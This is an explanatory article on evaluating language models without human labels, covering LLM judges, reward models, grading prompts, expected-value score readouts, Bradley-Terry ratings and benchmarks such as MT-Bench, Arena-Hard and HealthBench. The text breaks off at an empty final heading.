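# Evaluating language models without human labels: reward models built from prompts

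## What does it mean to evaluate a model without human labels?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and the people who build or use one need to know how good its answers are. Traditionally, human raters score the answers, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Since 2023, developers have given much of this work to a second language model, called the *judge*. The judge receives the question, the answer and written grading instructions, called the *grading prompt*, and returns a score or a verdict. This practice is also known as annotation-free evaluation because nobody collects human ratings to build the judge. An annotation, or label, is a verdict that a person has attached to a piece of data.

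### Scoring answers that have no answer key

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, set out a notation that covers both the model under evaluation and whatever does the scoring. A language model is a conditional probability distribution, π(y|x): given an input x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces them one at a time. The probability of a whole output of m tokens is therefore a product, in which each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it:

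π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Two draws from this distribution can be quite different answers to the same question, and both may be good. A *reward model* is a function r(x, y) that gives a number for how good output y is as a response to input x. The definition doesn't restrict how the number is computed, and Cai and colleagues count word-overlap formulas, trained neural networks, prompted language models and even a group of human annotators as reward models.

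For some tasks, such as sums and multiple-choice questions, r is easy to write down because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. Much of what people ask of language models has no single correct answer. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) gives the example of a blog post titled "Recipes for success this Holiday season". One good post might explain how to roast a turkey and another how to cope with the stress of holiday travel, and the two may share almost no phrases.

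Older metrics soften string matching by giving credit for partial overlap with a human-written text. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the human text, with a penalty for short outputs. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Neither tracks quality well on open-ended text. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) plotted BLEU against human ratings of dialogue and found what looked like random noise. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found correlations with human ratings of −0.88 for BLEU-4, the variant that counts sequences of up to four words, and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so the systems that people liked better tended to get lower scores.

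### Learning the score from human preferences

The standard remedy is to learn r from people's choices. An annotator sees an input with two outputs and marks one as better, which is a *pairwise comparison*. Developers then take a language model, fit it with a final layer that produces a single number in place of the next token, and adjust its parameters until the preferred outputs get the higher numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the procedure from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. In that model the probability that a rater prefers the chosen output y_c to the rejected output y_r depends only on the gap between their scores:

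P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The rater picks y_c half the time when the gap between the two scores is 0, and about 88% of the time when it is 2. Training minimises −log of this probability over all the comparisons, a penalty that falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at a gap of 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

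The method needs many comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, counts 1,418,091, which annotators delivered in weekly batches. Estimates of the price per label vary widely. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a verdict from a strong model at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) arrive at $1.30 by dividing the cost of an earlier crowdwork project, at least $60,000, by its number of samples. Their synthetic equivalent for general helpfulness cost $0.0102 per sample, roughly 1/130 as much. Human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of openly available reward models, cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, which is still ten to seventy times the cost of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic labels. Prices probably vary partly because some comparisons take more time or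 expertise than others. A Skywork annotator took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and comparing two proofs or two programs requires an expert.

Human labels also take time to collect. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. According to Lambert, a developer who signs a smaller contract with a specialist vendor, for around $500,000, can expect about six weeks of deliveries, and much of the early data is wasted while developer and vendor settle what they want. Developers have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead.

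Human labels also become outdated, because a reward model learns what separates better from worse among the outputs of particular models. When a newer model writes differently, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described this problem and addressed it by collecting human labels throughout training and refitting the reward model 19 times. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models that play social characters, measures the problem directly. The models' developers collected four batches of comparisons in late 2024, refitted the reward model after each, and tested every version on every batch. The figures are the percentage of human choices that each version predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50.

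| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Within a month, the September model had lost most of its advantage over guessing. Better chat models may not be the only cause. The developers note that later data barely improved accuracy on earlier batches, and infer that each batch had fairly distinct preference patterns. Accuracy recovered only when they bought new labels.

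### From a prompt to a reward model

Cai and colleagues describe a way to evaluate a model without human labels. They consider three tools for changing what a language model does: updating its parameters, steering it with a reward model, and adding a prompt z to its input, so that π(y|x) becomes π(y|x, z). They argue that developers can convert any of these tools into any other. Evaluation relies on converting a prompt into a reward model, which they describe three ways to do. In *direct prompting*, the judge reads the input and output with a grading prompt and writes a score, a choice or a pass/fail verdict. In *contrastive prompting*, a model answers the same input under a positive prompt for a good output and a negative prompt for a bad one. Each output is labeled according to the prompt that produced it, and the resulting pairs are used to train a reward model. In *contrastive scoring*,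 an output's score is how much more probable it is under the positive prompt than under the negative one.

All three rest on the assumption that the model has already learned a usable notion of a good answer and that a prompt can elicit it. The 2023 Llama 2 report includes an early test. Meta's researchers gave GPT-4 a one-line prompt to choose the better of two answers and compared its choices with those of their annotators. GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of the safety comparisons. Meta's own reward models, trained on more than a million labels, reached 63.2% and 64.5%. Meta's models had an advantage because the test comparisons came from the same annotation effort as their training data. GPT-4 still did better than the two publicly available trained reward models in the comparison.

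Replacing human labels with a prompted reward model changes the kind of error in an evaluation. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias. At a cent per verdict, it is easy to collect a very large number of verdicts that are all wrong in the same direction.

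### What "annotation-free" covers

Evaluating a model without human labels means that nobody gathered preference labels to build the scorer. Human judgment still enters, most deeply through the training of the judge. Developers usually prompt a model that has been through post-training, the stage that turns a model that has only learned to continue internet text into an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference annotations, in which annotators sometimes rewrote the better answer to improve it further. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) study judges for models that handle images as well as text, and observe that judges which learn from GPT or Claude "also indirectly rely on significant human annotation". According to Lambert, the leading models now get extensive training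 for judging in particular, because the laboratories need it and their customers use it. A team that prompts such a model can avoid spending money on labels partly because others have already paid for them.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) improved a judge without new preference labels. They took instructions that people had written to a chatbot and had a model answer each one. The model then altered the instruction slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version, which served as a poor answer to the original. The judge compared the two answers up to 15 times, and the researchers kept a line of reasoning that reached the right verdict, trained the judge on it and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same starting model reached 85.6% when they trained it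 on about 10,000 human annotations instead. The improvement therefore needed no human preferences, but we can't say the same of the initial 75.4%, because the starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had already been post-trained.

This indirect dependence on human labels can also bias the evaluation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies of those evaluations. Prompting avoids fine-tuning on such data for the task at hand, but the underlying model may still reflect its annotators' preferences.

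People also write the criteria. The grading prompt of MT-Bench, an influential 2023 test of chat models, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" for the judge to consider (reprinted in Lambert). Somebody decided that these qualities make an answer good, and an editor of medical leaflets would presumably leave out creativity. *MILE-RefHumEval* (Srun, Rastin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without ground-truth annotations, yet a "human-aligned schema" guides its judges. Some developers have a model write the criteria as a *rubric*, a list of separate items that the judge marks as met or not met. This moves the decision to whoever writes the prompt for the rubric. In one of Lambert's examples, that prompt fixes the number of items, their categories and the range of weights.

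### Training a scorer, checking it, correcting it

The last place where people's judgment is used is in checking whether the judge is any good. The phrase "without human annotations" can cause confusion because it can be true of how a judge was trained even when researchers rely on human annotations to show that it works. Lin and colleagues trained their judge on its own synthetic data, then tested it on benchmarks whose labels came partly from human experts. Srun and colleagues cite close alignment with human judgments as evidence for their method. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes human preference as still an important reference for validating automatic evaluators. The trusted verdicts used in such a check are called *gold labels*. A program can supply them where answers are right or wrong, but for open-ended text they usually come from people.

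Checking takes far fewer labels than training. Banerjee and colleagues had one model, Qwen-3-32B, label more than 100,000 pairs of helpfulness answers for training, and used another, gpt-oss-20b, to judge the resulting models. To check the second judge, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons for helpfulness and 50 for summarisation, which would cost $260 at $1.30 a label. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With 50 comparisons, a rate of about 75% has a margin of some 12 percentage points either way, so the check could reveal a very poor judge but could hardly distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. The check also didn't cover Qwen-3-32B, which had labelled the training data. The researchers report that, on average, 91.9% of that model's repeated votes on a helpfulness pair matched its own majority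 verdict. This is evidence of *reliability*, giving the same verdict again, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't establish *validity*, whether the judge measures what it is meant to measure.

Checking a reward model also requires cleaner labels than training one does. In one CharacterFlywheel experiment, three annotators assessed each pair. Training a reward model on the unanimous pairs left its accuracy unchanged at 59.0% when measured against the label of one annotator picked at random, but raised it from 66.8% to 70.9% when measured on pairs where all three agreed. A model trained on the random single labels did about as well on the unanimous pairs, at 71.0%. Disagreement among annotators had largely averaged out in training, but in the test it pulled every score towards 50% and hid the improvement.

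Human labels can also be used to correct a judge's results. Suppose a check finds that a judge passes ten answers in a hundred that people would fail. The evaluator can use the human verdicts to adjust the reported pass rate, but the result then depends on human labels even though the judge was built without them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if the aim is to match people, such adjustments should be relative to human preferences rather than an absolute standard, because a gap between judge and rater can reflect human bias as well as machine bias. Some errors can be reduced without human labels. To limit the effect of answer order, Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B vote 32 times on each pair, with the order shuffled, and kept the majority verdict.

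## How does a prompt turn a language model into a scorer?

Direct prompting is the plainest way to build a scorer, since it needs only a language model and some written instructions. Cai and colleagues write it as

r(x, y) = π₀(s | x, y, z)

where π₀ is the judge, z the grading prompt and s the score that the judge writes. The notation is a little loose. Its right-hand side is a probability, the chance that the judge writes s after reading x, y and z, whereas a reward model has to return a single number. An evaluator therefore also needs a rule for getting from the probabilities of the possible scores to one score, and the choice of rule affects accuracy.

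### From prompt to verdict

The evaluator starts with a template, and a program pastes each question and answer into it. A complete grading prompt can be as short as this:

> Below are a question and an AI assistant's answer. Rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the answer explains its subject to a newcomer.
>
> Question: [x goes here]
>
> Answer: [y goes here]
>
> At 1, a newcomer would learn nothing or come away with a false idea. At 3, a newcomer would get the main point but would have to look up several terms. At 5, a newcomer could explain the subject to a friend.
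>
> Reply with a single digit.

The judge processes this text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the instructions have worked, nearly all the probability falls on the digits 1 to 5. The program then records either the digit the judge writes or the probabilities of all five digits.

This simple procedure can still fail in a few ways. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, checked for several of them when scoring 1,600 news summaries with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. Each digit has to be a single token, or its probability can't be read off in one step. The judge also has to be about to write a digit, rather than a refusal or an opening remark. Narayanan added up the probability on the five digits in every run, and the total never fell below 0.9997. Prompts that were too long were cut from the front, which could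 remove the opening of a news article but never the criteria.

### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

With the prompt above, the judge gives each answer a single score. This takes one call per answer, and the evaluator can add another model later without regrading the earlier ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, expected that a single score might be too coarse to separate answers of similar quality, and that scores would probably shift with a different judge, because two judges can apply the same scale differently.

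The evaluator also has to pick a scale, and no single scale seems to be right in general. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested scales from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was best at least once. Choosing the scoring method separately for each combination beat a fixed scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, but the researchers used human ratings to make that choice, so an evaluator without ratings has to guess.

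In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, so nobody has to define a scale. Each comparison needs two answers and usually a second call with their order swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Comparing every pair among 20 models on 80 questions, in both orders, takes 30,400 calls, while scoring each answer once takes 1,600. The verdict is also only relative, so a preference between two wrong answers doesn't show that both are wrong.

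Zheng and colleagues ran both formats with GPT-4 and converted the single scores into comparisons. The formats rarely contradicted each other, but they often differed on whether there was a winner. On the first question of each conversation, both formats produced a winner in only 662 of 1,138 comparisons, and the winner was the same in 97% of those. In the other 476, at least one format produced a tie, or the pairwise verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

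Whether a judge is more accurate when choosing between two answers or scoring each separately seems to depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did best when it chose between the answers directly, with 90.5% accuracy against 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached at most 74.2% by choosing and 79.3% by scoring. The researchers suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer in its context. Longer conversations also make judging harder. When Zheng and colleagues split two-turn conversations into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier answer, so they had to show it both conversations in full.

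A rubric lists criteria, such as whether an answer about a headache mentions the symptoms that call for an emergency visit. The judge can mark them one at a time or all together. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that marking criteria avoids both the order effects of comparisons and the problem of calibrating a numerical scale. A reader can also see which criteria an answer failed.

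The drawback is that somebody has to write criteria for every question, and a quality that nobody listed doesn't affect the score. The criteria must also be clear enough to mark. *RuverBench*, the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), tests judges on research reports and programming work. It had to exclude ambiguous criteria and those with too little evidence to settle them, because they have no reproducible gold label, so it can't measure how judges handle the ambiguity they meet in practice.

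Splitting a judgment into clear, narrow criteria doesn't guarantee correct marks either, because each criterion may still be hard to check. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Each judge marked between 81% and 91% of those criteria correctly. On criteria made from software tests, where the judge had to work out whether a program would pass, accuracy ranged from 46% for the smallest model to 97% for GPT-5.

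### Reading out the verdict

Suppose that a judge reads two answers and assigns these probabilities to the five possible scores:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.04 |

The simplest readout is the score the judge writes. If the program samples the judge's next token from these probabilities, answer A gets a 4 in 45% of runs and a 3 in 30%. The program can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable score token, but then both answers get a 4, and the evaluator would conclude that they are equally good.

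The expected value uses all five probabilities. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

A: 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.63

B: 1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.04

Answer B now comes out ahead, because the judge put twice as much probability on a 5 and half as much on a 3.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) adopted this readout in *G-Eval* after noticing two problems with written scores. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores hardly varied. The judges also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers had it grade each text 20 times and used the share of runs that ended in each score. This method is less precise, since an average of 20 sampled scores for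 answer A above has a standard error of about 0.2, and 20 samples each would put A and B in the wrong order about once in fourteen attempts.

Using the probabilities in G-Eval brought only a modest gain for GPT-4, the stronger judge. Liu, Iter and colleagues measured the gain by rank correlation, which is 1 if judge and human raters put the texts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On news summaries, the probabilities raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, GPT-4 did worse with the probabilities, at 0.418 against 0.446. The researchers attribute this to how tau treats ties. It counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same or the opposite order, and tied pairs count as neither, so a judge that gives many ties avoids being wrong about them.

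Wang, Zhang and Choi provide a better test because they counted a tie as half right. They compared the expected value with the most probable token in 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set, and the expected value was more accurate in 92. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the benefit came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, the most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. The expected value picked the better answer in 72% of those tied pairs. Compared with the 50% credit for a tie, this adds about 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, out of a total improvement of 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

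A finer scale doesn't eliminate the ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, while Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%. Judges evidently don't use all the numbers available to them. A further refinement, which lowers an answer's score if the judge gives much probability to scores below the average, added 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

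In 2026, Liu, James and colleagues tested six small judges from several developers and also found that the expected value beat the most probable score in most of their usable runs. The readout has spread to other kinds of research too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, has GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the answer gets 34.

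Using the expected value assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. It also discards the spread of the distribution. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce 3.0, although the second result probably deserves a closer look.

### Should the judge reason first?

A grading prompt can instruct the judge to explain its assessment before giving a score. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The case for it is strongest when the judge has to work something out. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading.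 It still often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading, so the researchers then tried showing it a reference answer.

G-Eval uses a different kind of reasoning, in which the judge reads the task and the criterion once and writes a list of evaluation steps that become part of the grading prompt for every text. The judge doesn't reason about the particular text. For the coherence of a news summary, the steps were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in a logical order, and give a score. GPT-4's average correlation with the human raters was 0.514 with these steps and 0.500 without them, which is a small difference.

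Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning about the text before scoring it often makes a judge less accurate. They prompted the judge either to explain briefly before giving its verdict or to give only the verdict. In 40 comparisons using the expected value of the judge's scores, the verdict alone was more accurate in 30. Leaving out the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% with the expected value, and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most probable score.

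Having the judge write an explanation before it gives a score narrows the distribution of scores. Once it has written that an answer is thorough but slightly unclear, those words largely determine the score, which no longer reflects any uncertainty the judge had beforehand. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's single scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. This leaves little spread for the expected value to capture.

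Small judges are an exception when they choose between two answers without scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, chose correctly on 75.4% of the MT-Bench pairs when it wrote an explanation and on only 33.4% when it didn't, which is worse than guessing. Scoring both answers in the same prompt largely removed small judges' need for an explanation, perhaps because writing the two scores is itself an intermediate step.

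It isn't obvious how to reconcile the maths result with these findings, but the difference in prompts probably matters more than the difference in subject. Zheng and colleagues made the judge solve the problem, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a short justification, which can easily be a justification of a first impression. The simpler explanation, that reasoning helps with maths and code and hurts elsewhere, doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B's scores on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which were 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without. The maths result also comes from only twenty trials. None of the four judges in the later study was a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, so the study's results may not carry over to such models. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, includes both a prompt for a bare verdict and one in which the judge first writes its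 own answer, so evaluators can compare them on the same material.

### How far do detailed criteria help?

People who write grading prompts often spend most of their effort on the criteria. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested whether this effort brings a judge model's scores closer to human ratings. The study used eight datasets of texts that people had rated on a total of 34 criteria, from fluency to surprise, and compared three versions of each grading prompt. The first told the judge only to rate the quality of the response from 1 to 5. The second added the name of the criterion. The third also defined the criterion and described what each score means. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

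| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Criterion defined, scores described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped most judges, presumably because a judge that scores a story's general quality isn't measuring the same thing as human raters who scored it for surprise. Adding the full description of the criterion barely helped GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. The two smallest judges in the table improved the most with it, so a description may supply some of the information about the criterion that a weaker model lacks.

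Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. On TheNextChapter, a collection of machine-written stories, the correlation was 0.193 for general quality, 0.273 with the criterion named and 0.340 with the full description. One of its criteria is "logicality", which the human raters took to mean that a story obeys common sense. A judge that sees only the word could reasonably look for valid arguments instead. On Flask, a collection of answers to knowledge and problem-solving tasks, adding the description made almost no difference (0.409 without it, 0.408 with it). Detailed criteria are probably worth writing when a term has a special meaning, and less so when the judge would have understood it anyway. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may need even less explanation of ordinary terms, but they would still need special meanings explained.

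### From verdicts to a result for a model

An evaluation needs to combine hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one figure. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10, and the model's result is the mean of its 160 scores. In 2023, GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, got 2.61.

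An average score is easy to understand, but good models soon score near the top of the scale, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that among 20 leading models, only 22.6% of pairs had MT-Bench scores whose confidence intervals didn't overlap.

AlpacaEval reports a model's win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Both models respond to the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of responses in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. This is the expected value again, applied to a choice instead of a score. If the probabilities for three instructions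 were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 60%, whereas counting every probability above 0.5 as a win would give 67%.

A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 30% into 70%. The win rate is only informative for models about as strong as the baseline. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, had a win rate of 2.6%, and a slightly better or worse model would get nearly the same figure. The original win rate was also biased toward long answers, which Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled version corrects.

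Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to tell strong models apart. They began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A language model scored the prompts on seven qualities, including specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the researchers drew 500 from the clusters of prompts with high scores. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, where a heavy defeat counts for more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts per model and costs about $20. On the same 20 models, 87.4% of model pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap.

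Arena-Hard uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into ratings. It assigns a strength θᵢ to each language model i, rather than a score to each answer, and the probability that model i beats model j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C, with 100 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 80 times. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a gap in strength of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If A is 0.85 above B and B is 0.85 above C, then A is about 1.69 above C and should win 84 of their comparisons. A won 80, so no set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. With the average set to 0, these are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C.

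| Pair | Observed wins for the first model | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 68 |
| B against C | 70 | 68 |
| A against C | 80 | 82 |

The predictions miss each result by two wins, but they match every model's total. A won 150 comparisons, for example, and the fit predicts 68 + 82 = 150. The fit is worse when the results form a circle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70 times out of 100, all three strengths would be 0 and the predicted result of every pair would be 50 to 50. This can happen if the judge values different things in different pairs, and a reader couldn't detect it from the ratings alone.

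In Arena-Hard, each model is compared only with the baseline. If verdicts are counted as ordinary wins and losses, a model's strength relative to the baseline is ln(w/(1 − w)), where w is its win rate, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by win rate. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts results for pairs of models that the judge never compared. A model that beats the baseline 80% of the time has a strength of 1.39, and one that beats it 60% of the time has a strength of 0.41. The gap of 0.98 implies that the stronger model would beat the weaker one 73% of the time. This prediction may be wrong if, say, the weaker model is unusually good at whatever the stronger one is bad at. Li and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling the verdicts with replacement 100 times and recalculating the ratings each time. These intervals show only how much the ratings depend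 on the particular verdicts collected.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, relies on rubrics. It has 5,000 medical conversations and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Physicians wrote them for the particular conversation. Each criterion carries a number of points, which the judge doesn't see, and some carry negative points for things that an answer shouldn't do. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible:

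score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

*HealthBench* describes a woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin, and who fears needles and low blood sugar. Suppose the rubric gives 8 points for explaining how to recognise and treat low blood sugar, 5 for addressing the fear of needles and 3 for suggesting questions to ask the doctor, and subtracts 7 for advice to change a dose without consulting anyone. An answer that covers low blood sugar and needles, and gives no dangerous advice, gets 13 of 16 points, or 81%. If the judge wrongly decides that the answer encouraged her to change the dose by herself, the score drops to 6 of 16, or 38%. A single wrong verdict can therefore change the score for one conversation a great deal, and averaging over thousands of conversations only helps if the judge's errors go in both directions.

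Rubric scores may not carry over from one judge to another. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as the HealthBench judge instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations and stricter on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Because the size and direction of the shift depended on the kind of criterion, no single correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's. The developers therefore compared models only under the same judge and didn't compare their results with published HealthBench scores. Zheng and colleagues worried that single scores would shift with the judge, and the same concern evidently applies to rubrics.

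OpenAI still uses this design to support prominent claims. In April 2026 it released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers clinicians' use of chatbots for advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each conversation, and GPT-5.4 grades answers against the criteria. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own, 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 43.7 for answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access.

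The developers deliberately included many conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's models, which probably lowered those models' scores. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge may have raised them, because it was marking its own answers. Both effects probably differ between physicians and rival models, so the 15-point lead over the physicians is harder to interpret than GPT-5.4's 11-point gain from running in the clinicians' version.

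## Can a model's probabilities do the scoring without a written verdict?

The expected-value readout uses a judge's probabilities for a handful of score tokens. Several other methods use the probability of the answer itself instead of asking for a score. The evaluator gives a model the question and an existing answer, and the model computes the probability of each answer token given everything before it. This takes one pass through the text, and the model writes nothing.

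Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, built a scorer this way. Their prompt z names the task and the quality of interest, and the score is the log-probability of the answer after that prompt, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, z)

To score the fluency of a news summary, for example, an evaluator writes a prompt asking for "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the article and places the existing summary after it. The method assumes that a model prompted for good text will give good text a higher probability than bad text. Every token has the same weight, so a wrong dosage in a medical answer affects the score no more than an odd adjective with the same probability.

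Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 37 datasets and 22 qualities. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, the average rank correlation with the raters was 0.402 for coherence and 0.372 for fluency. Without the instruction naming the quality, the correlations were 0.380 and 0.358. Most of the agreement therefore came from how probable the summary was in general. An evaluator who asked for separate fluency and relevance scores would probably get much the same number for both.

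Post-training can also make a model's probabilities a worse measure of quality. When two 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 scored whole conversations on ten qualities, the earlier version's scores had an average correlation of 0.543 with human ratings. The average was only 0.135 for the later version, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The later version did better on news summaries, however, and Fu and colleagues do not settle why the results differ.

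### Short answers and ordinary words

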